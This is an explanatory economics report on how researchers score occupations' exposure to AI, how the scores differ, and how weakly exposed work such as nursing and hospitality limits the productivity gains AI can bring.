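# Which jobs are exposed to AI, and why low exposure in work such as nursing and hospitality limits productivity gains

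## What exposure and productivity mean

An occupation's exposure to AI is the degree to which AI could do or speed up its work. To estimate it, economists list what people in the occupation do, judge which of those activities AI could help with, and combine the judgements into a score. Writers, programmers and customer-service staff score high on most recent estimates. Nurses, cooks and hotel cleaners score low because they spend so much of their day physically caring for patients, preparing food or cleaning rooms. A high score does not predict job losses. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a column from the Washington research centre Equitable Growth, describes exposure as the potential for AI to interact with a job and calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement.

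Public interest in these scores has mostly been about who might lose work, but the scores also matter for growth. A country's income depends on how much its workers produce per hour. If AI greatly speeds up some jobs and leaves others nearly unchanged, those other jobs limit how much the country can gain.

### Why economists divide jobs into tasks

Economists used to gauge the demands of a job by the average schooling of the people who held it. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, instead treated work as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform. Autor and Price (2013), in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*, later defined a task as a unit of work activity that produces output, while a skill is something a worker has.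 The difference matters because a machine can take over a task without having the worker's skills. Cash machines replaced much of what bank tellers did, although they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

In the 2003 scheme, a task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Adding up a ledger and moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line were routine. Driving through city traffic and reading a scrawled cheque were not, because nobody could write down the rules people follow to do them. Machines now do both, so the boundary has moved a long way, but researchers still sort the tasks within a job by whether a machine can do them.

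Autor and colleagues wrote the idea as an equation for output, Q:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here L_R is labour spent on routine tasks, C is computer capital, L_N is labour spent on nonroutine tasks, and β is a number between 0 and 1. The bracket adds computer capital to routine labour, so one can replace the other. Nonroutine labour multiplies the bracket. When computers get cheaper, firms buy more of them and need fewer people for routine tasks, and the people doing nonroutine tasks become more productive because they have more routine input to work with. But the gains shrink as routine input grows. If β is one half, doubling routine input with the same nonroutine labour raises output by only 41%.

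The US data from 1960 to 1998 fitted this picture fairly well. From the 1970s on, routine work shrank and nonroutine analytic and interactive work grew, mainly in the industries that computerised fastest. The model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the work done within the same occupations, which would not show up in a count of how many people worked in each one.

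This approach requires a list of tasks, which most researchers take from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks, abilities and working conditions of each occupation. O*NET's *Task Statements* file has 18,838 entries, each tied to a single occupation. For registered nurses, O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* lists tasks such as giving medications and watching for side effects, and recording patients' medical information and vital signs. O*NET's *Task Ratings* add how important, relevant and frequent each task is. A task counts as "core" if its relevance is at least 67% and its average importance is at least 3 on a five-point scale. The ratings come from people who do the job and from occupational experts, and O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that such data exist for 912 occupations. The August 2026 release added new data from workers and experts for 208 of them, so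 the descriptions differ in age.

To score an occupation, researchers combine the ratings of its tasks. *Towards the Terminator Economy* (Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues, 2024), for instance, rates how well AI could perform each task from 1 to 5, then averages the ratings within each occupation, giving more weight to tasks that are relevant, important and frequent. These weights reflect how often a task comes up but not how long it takes. A nurse may record vital signs many times in a shift without spending much of the shift on it. A score of this type is therefore not a share of working hours, and any productivity calculation needs data on hours.

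### How 47% of US jobs came to be "at risk"

In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was in occupations at high risk of computerisation, perhaps within a decade or two. This is the best-known estimate in the field, though it predates today's AI systems. Frey and Osborne started from three things they thought machines would continue to do badly: perceiving and handling objects in cluttered places, creative work, and social intelligence. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they then hand-labelled the 70 occupations they felt surest about, marking each 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks and 0 if not.

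Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand and used a statistical model to assess the rest. They described each of 702 occupations with nine O*NET variables, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a classification model on the hand labels and these variables, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for every occupation, including the original 70. They classed occupations with a probability above 0.7 as high risk, and these occupations employed 47% of workers.

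Frey and Osborne trained the model on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is a good result, but it measures how well the model reproduced the group's own opinions, as no occupation in the test had actually been automated. The individual scores also give some reason for caution. Waiters got 0.94 although the group had labelled them 0, because on the nine variables they resembled occupations labelled 1. Frey and Osborne saw such disagreements as a strength, a way to correct mistaken labels. Registered nurses got 0.009, while restaurant cooks got 0.96 and hotel desk clerks 0.94, so by these scores much of the work in hotels and restaurants looked highly exposed.

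Critics objected mainly that Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations rather than tasks. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) pointed out that machines usually take over certain tasks and seldom a whole occupation, and that people with the same job title can do quite different work. They used an international survey in which workers reported their tasks, estimated how these related to Frey and Osborne's scores, and recalculated the risk. The estimated share of US jobs at high risk fell from 47% to 9%. Even in occupations rated high-risk, most people did some work that was hard to automate, often face to face with others.

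Arntz and colleagues accepted Frey and Osborne's view of what machines could do, but reached a lower estimate by looking at workers' own tasks. Both figures are the wrong measure for productivity because they count only jobs that machines could take over more or less entirely. A job in which a machine could do a fifth of the work is classed as safe, and the possible gain is left out. Frey and Osborne acknowledged that their method omitted automation that merely frees people's time for other tasks. Later exposure scores mostly record how exposed each job is. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets* reports that, ten years after their original estimate, Frey and Osborne judged that generative AI had widened the scope for automation but would also raise the value of communicating in person.

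### Exposure, adoption, productivity and employment

People often slide from "AI could do this" to "these jobs will go". There are several steps in between, and each can fail.

If software could draft a nurse's record of vital signs from a monitor and a few spoken words, then recording vital signs is an exposed task. Adoption is whether the hospital buys the software and the nurses use it, and it depends on price, law and habit as well as on what the software can do. Wages matter a lot. Frey and Osborne cite evidence that cotton spinners mechanised first in Britain in the eighteenth century because British labour was expensive compared with machinery. A restaurant with low-paid staff may decide against a machine that works well because it would cost more than the labour it saves. Brookings, a Washington think tank, noted in a 2026 research review that several clerical occupations rank high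 on exposure but low on actual use, and that fewer than one in five US firms were using AI in any capacity.

If the nurses do use it, their output per hour may or may not rise. They might treat more patients, or they might spend so long checking the drafts that they save no time. Most of the workplace studies that Brookings reviewed found a productivity gain, but one found that AI slowed software developers down.

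Exposure is linked even less directly to employment than to productivity. Colombo and colleagues, following the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo, separate three effects of a new technology on the demand for labour. It displaces people from tasks that machines take over. It lowers costs, which can increase sales and so the need for staff. It also creates new tasks. Together, these effects can raise or lower the demand for labour, and an exposure score doesn't measure the last two.

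*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) compares Frey and Osborne's old risk scores with changes in US employment between 2019 and 2024 for 70 matched occupations. Employment fell by an average of 3% in the high-risk occupations and 6% in the moderate-risk ones, and both groups did worse than the low-risk occupations, so the scores had some value as a warning. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, but it rose by 28% among industrial truck operators, who had a risk score of 0.93, and average wages in the high-risk group rose by 26%. A single occupation can shift these averages. The number of fashion models more than doubled, and without them the average fall in the high-risk group would also be about 6%. The sample was also unusual, because the 70 occupations came from the two extremes of a newer exposure score based on the use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Employment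 grew by about 4% in the occupations most exposed by that score and fell by about 1% in the least exposed. The period included the pandemic, and most firms had hardly begun to use generative AI, so the figures cannot settle how AI affects employment, but they do show that exposure is a poor proxy for that effect.

### What a gain in productivity is

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It can rise because people work with more equipment, or because they and their equipment get more done. Economists separate the two using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. In the usual approximation, growth in output per hour equals growth in TFP plus capital's share of income, often about a third, times growth in capital per hour. If a hotel chain installs check-in kiosks that raise its capital per hour worked by 6%, that alone should add about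 2% to output per hour. If output per hour rises by 3%, the remaining 1% is TFP growth. Estimates of AI's effect differ partly because some refer to TFP and others to labour productivity, which also includes the gain from adding new computers.

Exposure limits how much AI can raise productivity. Suppose a job takes 40 hours a week and consists of ten four-hour tasks. If AI halves the time needed for two of them, the week's work takes 36 hours. If the worker still works 40 hours and uses the freed time to do more of the whole job, output rises by a factor of 40/36, or about 11%. When AI cuts the time for a share s of the work by a fraction c, output per hour can rise by at most 1/(1 − sc) − 1.

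Most of the freed time goes back into work that AI does not speed up. Producing more requires doing more of all ten tasks, so about three and a half of the four hours saved go to the eight tasks that take as long as before. Better AI would not help much. Even if it did its two tasks instantly, the week's work would still take 32 hours, so the gain could not exceed 25%.

Even the 11% is an upper limit. A night receptionist who finishes the paperwork early still has to stay at the desk, so output per hour doesn't rise unless more guests arrive. A nurse may spend the saved time talking to a frightened patient, which is valuable but doesn't increase the number of patients treated. If the employer instead cut the job to 36 hours, output per hour in that job would rise by the full 11%, but the economy would produce no more unless the freed hours were used for production elsewhere.

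It also matters whether AI raises productivity once or raises its growth rate permanently. If the software in the example spread over ten years, it would add about one percentage point to annual productivity growth during that decade. Growth would then return to its old rate, with output per hour 11% higher than it would otherwise have been. A permanent extra percentage point of growth would leave output per hour about a third higher after thirty years, and the gap would keep widening. For AI to have that effect, the eight untouched tasks would have to start changing too, or AI would have to speed up the discovery of better ways to do everything.

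As in the ten-task job, AI changes some of an economy's work quickly and some hardly at all. On a widely used International Monetary Fund measure, about 41% of US workers and 33% of UK workers are in weakly exposed occupations, the measure's lowest group. Unlike a single job, an economy can also shift workers and spending from one kind of work to another. Services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to other things, and this Baumol effect may draw more workers and spending towards the work that AI changes least. How much can productivity rise if AI barely changes a large share of the work?

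## Scores made by rating tasks and abilities

To estimate how much low-exposure work limits productivity gains, economists first need to know how much of it there is, and their answer depends on how they rate exposure. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. Most later researchers have rated the abilities or tasks each occupation involves, then averaged the ratings. Their scores are fairly consistent on which jobs are least exposed to AI, but much less so on how many jobs are exposed.

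### Matching AI to human abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the first version of their AI Occupational Exposure index in 2018, and researchers still use it as a standard of comparison. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, describes how they built it in *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026). Experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, assessed progress in particular applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, then judged how closely each application relates to each of the human abilities in O*NET. These abilities include oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm–hand steadiness. From the judgements, Felten, Raj and Seamans worked out how exposed each ability is, and they averaged over the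 abilities an occupation needs, giving more weight to the important ones:

occupation's score = Σ (importance of ability × exposure of ability) / Σ importance of ability

Suppose, with invented figures, that oral comprehension has an exposure of 0.8, inductive reasoning 0.7 and arm–hand steadiness 0.1, and that no other abilities count. If their importance to an accountant is 4, 4 and 1, the accountant scores (3.2 + 2.8 + 0.1)/9, or 0.68. If their importance to a nurse is 4, 4 and 3, the nurse scores 0.57. The scores are fairly close because both jobs require listening and reasoning, although the nurse does much of this at a bedside while working with both hands.

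An ability-based score therefore reflects the abilities a job requires, not the tasks a worker uses them for. The ILO brief adds that the experts may have been too optimistic about AI, and that the crowd-sourced links between AI applications and abilities may oversimplify real work.

### Asking whether AI would halve the time

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated tasks directly. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They took 19,265 tasks and 2,087 broader work activities from O*NET and asked whether a large language model, the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT, could cut the time each one takes by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if the person who receives the work would not notice or care that AI had helped. Each task or activity goes into one of four classes:

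- E0, no exposure: the model would not halve the time, or would lower the quality. Tasks that need a lot of in-person contact also belong here.
- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone could halve the time.
- E2, exposure through added software: a chatbot alone could not halve the time, but software built on top of it could.
- E3, exposure through images: the time would halve if the system could also read and create images.

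Eloundou and colleagues merged E3 into E2 for their analysis. Their main score, β, is 1 for a task in E1, one half for a task in E2, and 0 for a task in E0. The half reflects the extra investment that new software would need. They also calculated a lower bound, α, which counts only E1, and an upper bound, ζ, which counts E1 and E2 fully. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks, with O*NET's core tasks counting twice as much as supplemental ones.

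The arithmetic is easy to follow for a nurse with only four tasks. The classes and hours below are illustrative.

| Task | Class | Score | Weight | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record medical information and vital signs | E2 | ½ | 2 | 15% |
| Give medications and watch for side effects | E0 | 0 | 2 | 30% |
| Set up and monitor ventilators and catheters | E0 | 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Write a leaflet explaining a treatment | E1 | 1 | 1 | 5% |

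β = (2 × ½ + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 7 = 2/7, or about 0.29

α counts only the leaflet, so it is 1/7, or 0.14. ζ gives full credit for software that records vital signs, so it is 3/7, or 0.43. If AI halved the time for the leaflet and the record-keeping, the nurse would save only 10% of the working week. β is much higher than 10% because it ignores how many hours each task takes and counts a task whose time is halved as fully exposed. β can also be too low, because a task that AI shortens by 40% scores 0, the same as a task that AI cannot shorten at all.

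Both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, sorted activities into the classes. Eloundou and colleagues labelled the clearly physical activities themselves and gave most of the rest to annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI. These annotators knew the models well but came from a narrow range of jobs, and they mostly did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. The occupation can matter a great deal, because an activity such as "Execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier cashing a cheque and an online merchant e-mailing a confirmation.

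People and GPT-4 agreed on 81% of tasks about whether a chatbot alone would be enough, but they would have agreed on about 75% by chance. This is because each put only about 15% of tasks in that category (E1), and random labels in those proportions would usually match. The correlation between their labels was 0.22. It rose to 0.65 when software built on the model counted in full, so people and GPT-4 agreed more about whether AI could ever help with a task than about whether a chatbot already could. Averaging over a whole occupation cancels many of the disagreements, and the two sets of occupation scores look much alike.

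By β, about 80% of US workers were in occupations where at least 10% of tasks were exposed, and 19% were in occupations where more than half were. Thirty-four occupations had no exposed tasks under any measure, including short-order cooks, dishwashers, and the attendants who clear tables and help bartenders. Hospitals scored among the more exposed industries, even though many of their staff do hands-on work.

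### How much credit for software nobody has built

In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) tested how much the results depend on the half point for E2 and E3. The researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had seven open-weight models rate all 18,796 pairs of occupation and task in a recent edition of O*NET. Anybody can download and run open-weight models, so others can repeat the exercise.

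The 2026 instructions keep the 2023 question about whether AI could halve the time a task takes, but update the AI it refers to. In 2023, raters had to imagine a chatbot that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year. The 2026 instructions describe a system that makes plans, browses the web, fills in forms and works in ordinary office software with the worker's permission. It still has no hands, sensors or special connection to an employer's internal systems.

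In the main version, each model also received up to five passages from recent news and research and six facts about working conditions in the occupation, such as how often people talk face to face. It had to split the task into two to five smaller steps and classify the task by the steps that take up most of the time. Under this rule, a brief piece of writing during a long physical examination does not make the examination exposed. Mouchel and colleagues then weighted each task by its estimated share of working time, based on how often workers do it.

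They replaced the fixed half point with a variable, δ:

task's score = 1 for E1, δ for E2 or E3, 0 for E0

δ sets how much weight a score gives to software that nobody has yet built, from none at 0 to full weight at 1. When it is 0, only what a general AI system can do unaided counts. In the four-task example, raising δ from 0 to 1 increases the nurse's score from 0.14 to 0.43. Mouchel and colleagues counted, in millions, the US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. They compared GPT-4's 2023 ratings with the plain average of the seven models' ratings and with an average weighted to fit records of how people use Anthropic's AI, Claude.

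| Credit for unbuilt software (δ) | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings, plain average | 2026 ratings, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The new ratings put more workers above the line than the 2023 ratings do when unbuilt software gets little or no credit, but far fewer when it gets full credit. This is because the newer models placed only 12% to 24% of tasks in E2 or E3, compared with 41% for GPT-4, while six of the seven newer models put more tasks in E1 than GPT-4 did.

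The number of exposed workers varies so much partly because of the cut-off at 0.5, since a small change in score can move a large occupation across it. On the 2023 ratings, the number of exposed workers grows more than thirteenfold as δ goes from 0 to 1, while average exposure grows less than fourfold, from 0.15 to 0.56. A count of exposed workers is therefore less robust than the scores it is based on.

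Mouchel and colleagues call the choice of δ normative and say no data can settle it. That is right for deciding who deserves retraining, but less clearly right for estimating productivity gains. Software that does not exist saves no time this year, so δ should be 0 in an estimate of today's gains. For an estimate ten years ahead, the right δ depends on how much of the software firms will build and what it will cost, which are hard to forecast but still questions of fact.

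The instructions affected the results about as much as the credit did. The models' plain average put 39 million workers above 0.5 when the instructions included the passages, the working conditions and the step-by-step procedure, and 69 million when they didn't. Mouchel and colleagues removed all three together, so the comparison doesn't show which one lowered the scores.

The fitted version changed some occupations' scores substantially. Market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89 and paralegals from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21 and general paediatricians from 0.48 to 0.05. Healthcare practitioners were among the groups whose scores fell most. Fitting generally lowers scores because only 7.6% of tasks had any recorded Claude use. It also gave half the weight to the model that gave the lowest scores of the seven. The plain average of the models' scores is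 the better guide to what AI could do.

AI may still save some time on tasks with low scores. The fitted version placed 24% of the tasks for which people used Claude in E0. Most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. For a nurse or a paediatrician, the minutes saved can add up even if AI doesn't halve the time needed for any single task.

Raising δ does not change the score of an occupation whose tasks are all in E0, so the bottom of the ranking is more stable than the top. The lowest-paid fifth of workers had an average score of 0.18 on the 2023 ratings and 0.13 on the newer plain average, so better AI did not raise their score. The models used for the ratings may have been too cautious, since they were much smaller than the leading systems whose abilities they rated. The news articles also covered office work far better than work in kitchens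 or hospital wards, and no independent group of people checked the labels.

### Counting what start-ups sell

Task ratings don't measure whether anyone wants to build the software. In *Follow the money*, Fenoaltea, Mazzilli and colleagues (2026) looked at what AI start-ups were making. They collected descriptions of 958 AI companies that Y Combinator, an American investor in young firms, funded between 2005 and March 2024. They paired every company with each of 1,016 occupations, which made nearly a million pairs, and gave each pair of short descriptions to Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. The model answered yes or no to whether the product could "directly replace humans in performing some of the described job's tasks". An occupation's score is the number of companies that received a yes, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

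On the start-up measure, general office clerks scored highest, and data scientists and market research analysts also scored high. Many professions that look highly exposed on Felten's index scored low, including judges, marriage counsellors and high-school teachers. Lawyers and database administrators need similar reasoning abilities, so they have nearly the same score on Felten's index, but on the start-up measure database administrators scored about 0.8 and lawyers about 0.05.

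Fenoaltea and colleagues argue that the gap exists because investors avoid work in which a mistake can be disastrous or in which, for ethical reasons, society wants a human to take responsibility. Their data give this some support. Among the occupations that score highest on Felten's index, critical thinking was a crucial skill in about 65% of those that start-ups mostly ignored and in about 25% of those they targeted most.

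But the wording of the question may explain part of the result. A tool that helps a lawyer find precedents does not replace the lawyer, so Llama might well answer no, even if the tool saves hours of work and so raises the lawyer's productivity. In 2023, Eloundou and colleagues described a company selling legal research software built on language models. In the index that Mouchel and colleagues fitted to Claude use, legal occupations as a group scored 0.60, up from 0.49 on the 2023 ratings.

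Counting companies has other drawbacks. Ten firms selling similar office assistants raise a clerk's score ten times as much as one firm with an excellent product. The count also omits what large technology companies develop themselves. Fenoaltea and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the exercise with 830 European start-ups, and with the stronger model GPT-4o in place of Llama, so the ranking does not depend on one investor's choices or on one small model. They also conclude that AI will spread gradually, but a count of companies up to early 2024 is weak evidence of how fast it will spread.

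Food preparation was also among the least exposed industries on this measure, along with construction and farming. Health care fell in the middle. Most of its occupations scored low, but its billing, scheduling and documentation work is the kind that start-ups target.

### Where the measures agree

In February 2026 the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, collected seven exposure measures in one dataset. *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage* (Adhikari, 2026) lists them. Two are the human and GPT-4 ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. Two more, by Eisfeldt and colleagues, use a model to score how much generative AI could raise productivity in all of an occupation's tasks or in its core tasks. The others are Felten's index, a score that Tomlinson and colleagues derived from conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, and a measure by Michael Webb that compares tasks with AI patents.

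The Budget Lab combined six of the measures into a single score using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much of their shared variation as possible. It left out Webb's measure because it had much less in common with the rest. The other six agree partly because four of them come from only two studies, but Felten's index and the Copilot score use quite different data and still agree with the others. The combined score also matched the ranking of occupations by Claude use better than any single measure did, though all of them left much of the variation in use unexplained.

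Webb extracted pairs of verbs and nouns from the titles of AI patents and looked for the same pairs in O*NET's task descriptions. According to the ILO, patents show which technologies inventors are working on but not which ones firms adopt, and companies leave many important uses of AI unpatented. Webb's method gives fairly high scores to some production work, which mostly scores low in ratings of exposure to language models.

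The ILO brief shows a larger divide between the scores when it compares them with pay. Frey and Osborne's scores from 2013 have a correlation of −0.56 with wages, so they mark mainly low-paid work as exposed. Scores from the following decade tend to rate better-paid work as more exposed, with correlations of 0.54 for Felten's index, 0.42 for the scores by Eloundou and colleagues, and 0.27 for Webb's.

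Frey and Osborne rated restaurant cooks as highly exposed, but Eloundou and colleagues found no exposed tasks for short-order cooks. Cooking had changed little between the two studies. The ratings differ because Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including machines that move things, while Eloundou and colleagues considered only language models and software built on them.

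Recent measures differ mainly in how they score the most exposed occupations. Fenoaltea and colleagues divided occupations into thirds by their scores on Felten's index. Nearly all those in the lowest third also scored low on the start-up measure, whatever education they required, while start-up scores in the highest third varied widely. These differences may not matter much for some purposes. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, reports consistent labour-market results across five exposure measures.

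### How far to trust the scores

The measures' agreement about the least exposed jobs offers little reassurance, because most of them share the same limits on what counts as AI. Eloundou and colleagues told raters that the model had no physical abilities, and that tasks with a high degree of human interaction belonged in E0. The 2026 instructions also ruled out hands and sensors. A dishwasher's low score therefore follows largely from the definition of AI. The score accurately describes what software can do for a dishwasher, but it cannot show that machines are unable to do the job. When Fenoaltea and colleagues made a preliminary version of their measure using only robotics start-ups, several occupations with low scores were highly exposed.

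The age of the labels is another problem. Anthropic still used the 2023 task ratings in a measure it published in March 2026. Mouchel and colleagues point out that this measure counts any task rated E0 in 2023 as unexposed, however much people now use Claude for it. People who quote a score seldom repeat the warnings that came with it. Cohere (2026), an AI company, traced how the 2023 scores are used in policy work and found that their limits of time, place and job classification compound as the scores are reused.

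Old labels may distort the scores of weakly exposed work less than one might expect. When Mouchel and colleagues re-rated the tasks, more than 70% of the changes involved tasks that GPT-4 had placed in E2. Most of AI's gains since 2023 have been in computer work, where the raters already expected software to help eventually.

The ILO brief warns that AI models used to rate exposure may overrate their own abilities or misjudge work that depends on touch and experience, because they learn from text and not from workplaces. Equitable Growth cites research by Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico showing that scores vary substantially with the model that does the rating. Mouchel and colleagues gave seven models the same instructions and tasks, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.37. Scores from a single model can also vary. GPT-4's average rating for an occupation fell from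 0.33 to 0.26 when Eloundou and colleagues slightly changed the wording of their instructions.

Human raters may also rate exposure inaccurately. Specialists in AI often know little about the jobs, and the ILO brief notes that workers asked about their own jobs may misjudge the technology because they fear it or have never used it. Averaging the scores of several models makes the result less dependent on one model's quirks, but does not remove errors they all share.

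Averaging over tasks also ignores how they fit together. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) summarises recent criticism on this point. Two jobs with the same average score can gain very different amounts. If a clerk reads a request, looks up a file and drafts a reply, software that can do all three might handle the whole sequence unaided. If a nurse's exposed tasks come between physical ones, the nurse has to start the software, check its work and return to the patient each time. Some tasks also delay everything that follows. Drafting discharge letters in seconds doesn't free hospital beds any sooner if patients still wait hours for their medicines.

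Eloundou and colleagues conceded much of this, writing that their analysis would be largely invalid if tasks do not represent how people do most of their work. They also tried weighting tasks by importance and found little change in the overall results, though barbers had come out as fairly exposed without the weights. Weighting addresses the complaint about unimportant tasks but not the one about sequences, because the result is still an average.

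Researchers usually deal with outdated scores by rating the tasks again. Mouchel and colleagues designed their index to update on a schedule. It re-rates a task only when the most relevant evidence about it changes, and it keeps the older scores so that anyone can see what changed. Dominski and Lee (2025) also built a score meant to change as AI improves. They had models including ChatGPT 4o and Claude assess tasks, and compared the results with recent changes in employment and working hours.

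Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, tried to measure exposure without depending on any particular AI model. He started from Moravec's paradox, the observation that much of what people do without thinking, such as walking or grasping, is harder for machines than what people find difficult, such as advanced calculation. He scored about 19,000 O*NET tasks on features that should make them easier or harder for AI, including how much data exists to learn from and how much the work depends on knowledge people cannot put into words. Management and scientific occupations scored highest, and maintenance, farming and construction lowest. Manual work thus still ranks at the bottom in an index that is not based on what today's chatbots can do, though the index uses the same task lists as other measures.

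Even with new ratings, the scores leave out wages and prices, which they were never meant to include, and they reflect jobs as people do them now. Scores built on O*NET also reflect American jobs, which may differ from the same jobs elsewhere.

Much of the detail in occupation scores may matter little for comparing countries. Murugan and colleagues applied scores from the ILO to employment in 141 countries. The share of workers in white-collar jobs accounted for 91% of the differences in national exposure, so ranking countries by that share alone would have produced nearly the same order.

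## How many US and UK jobs are weakly exposed

The most widely quoted estimates of how many jobs are weakly exposed come from economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The UK Government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) gives these estimates as shares of workers in the UK, the US and the average advanced economy.

| | Highly exposed, high complementarity | Highly exposed, low complementarity | Weakly exposed |
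|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average advanced economy | 26% | 32% | 42% |

The US row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Complementarity is how much an occupation's social and physical setting makes AI more likely to assist workers than to replace them.

These figures mean that a third of UK workers and two fifths of US workers hold jobs in the less exposed half of a list of occupations, not that AI can do almost nothing for them.

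### Where the IMF draws the line

*Labor Market Exposure to AI* (Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues, 2023) starts from Felten's ability-based index. It classes occupations that score above the median occupation as highly exposed and those below it as weakly exposed, then uses national surveys to count the workers in each group.

Occupations count as weakly exposed if they score below the median, so half of all occupations are weakly exposed whatever AI can do. The share of workers who are weakly exposed depends only on how many people work in those occupations. If every occupation employed the same number of people, the share would be 50% in every country. In the UK it is 33%, because about two-thirds of workers are in the more exposed half of occupations, including about 40% in the top fifth. If AI became twice as good at everything, every score would rise, and so would the median, leaving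 the UK share at 33%.

The median is an arbitrary cutoff for weak exposure, and a slightly different cutoff gives quite a different count. Lowering it from the 50th percentile of occupations to the 40th would shrink the weakly exposed group in the UK from a third of workers to about a quarter.

Pizzinelli and colleagues wrote that the index is not suited to a headline figure for how many workers are exposed in absolute terms, and that trying to produce one would be imprudent while AI was changing so fast. *Gen-AI*, a later IMF note by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (2024), brought the figures to a wide audience and repeats the warning that the measure is relative. But its summary begins with such a headline figure, that almost 40% of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. It also describes weakly exposed occupations as having "minimal or no potential for AI application". That may be true of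 dishwashers, one of the note's examples, but a median split cannot establish it for the whole group, because an occupation just below the line has nearly the same score as one just above it.

Pizzinelli and colleagues class surgeons as weakly exposed, while Cazzaniga and colleagues, using the same index, class them as highly exposed. The way the researchers converted job codes could explain the difference. Felten's index uses American codes and the IMF counts use international ones. Where one international code covers several American occupations, the researchers averaged the scores, and averaging surgeons with other doctors might raise the surgeons' score enough to class them as highly exposed.

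The figure for the average advanced economy is also slightly uncertain. Cazzaniga and colleagues put 60% of its workers in highly exposed occupations, which leaves 40% weakly exposed rather than 42%. They calculated that average from 72 broad occupational groups but used 436 detailed ones for the UK and the US, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The weakly exposed share also varies widely among advanced economies, from 22.5% to 53.6%.

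The UK Government describes exposure on this measure as how far AI could in theory carry out a job's tasks, which is not quite right because Felten's index rates abilities rather than tasks. The government's document also cautions that nobody has extensively checked such indices against what happened in workplaces, and that readers should treat them as indicative.

### How complementarity divides the exposed jobs

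Lawyers and telemarketers have similar scores on Felten's index, but a court is unlikely to let software argue a case alone, while a company may gladly let it make sales calls. Pizzinelli and colleagues built their complementarity score, θ, to separate such jobs. They chose 11 of the 57 "work contexts" in O*NET, added a measure of training, and arranged these in six components:

- Communication: talking face to face, and public speaking.
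- Responsibility: for outcomes, and for other people's health.
- Physical conditions: working outdoors, and working physically close to others.
- Criticality: how serious errors are, how freely the worker makes decisions, and how often.
- Routine: how little of the job is already automated, and how unstructured it is.
- Skills: O*NET's "job zone", which grades occupations from 1 to 5 by the education, training and experience they need.

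Each context has a score from 0 to 100, and the researchers multiplied the job zone by 20 to put it on a similar scale. They averaged the scores within each component, averaged the six components, and divided by 100. The resulting θ runs from 0.31 for hand cutters and trimmers to 0.78 for oral and maxillofacial surgeons, with a median of 0.58. They then reduced each occupation's exposure according to how far its θ lies above the minimum:

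adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − 0.31))

Suppose a nurse's job has these invented scores: 75 for communication, 80 for responsibility, 55 for physical conditions, 75 for criticality, 45 for routine and 60 for skills. The average is 65, so θ is 0.65 and the multiplier is 0.66. If the nurse's exposure was 0.57, the adjustment lowers it to 0.38. Even for the occupation with the highest θ, the adjustment removes only 47% of exposure.

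A lower adjusted score means a lower risk that AI replaces the worker, but not necessarily that AI would save the worker less time, so the unadjusted score is the better starting point for questions about productivity.

Adjusting for complementarity does not change the 33% and 41%, because the IMF economists define weak exposure by exposure alone and use complementarity only to divide the highly exposed workers. Weakly exposed jobs also vary in complementarity. Pizzinelli and colleagues found that 51.9% of UK workers were in high-complementarity occupations, across all levels of exposure. Subtracting the 35% who are also highly exposed leaves about 17% of UK workers in jobs with weak exposure and high complementarity, roughly half of the weakly exposed group. The same calculation for the US gives about 20%, also roughly half. Cazzaniga and colleagues group all weakly exposed jobs together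 because whether AI would assist or replace someone matters little if AI has little to do with the core of the job.

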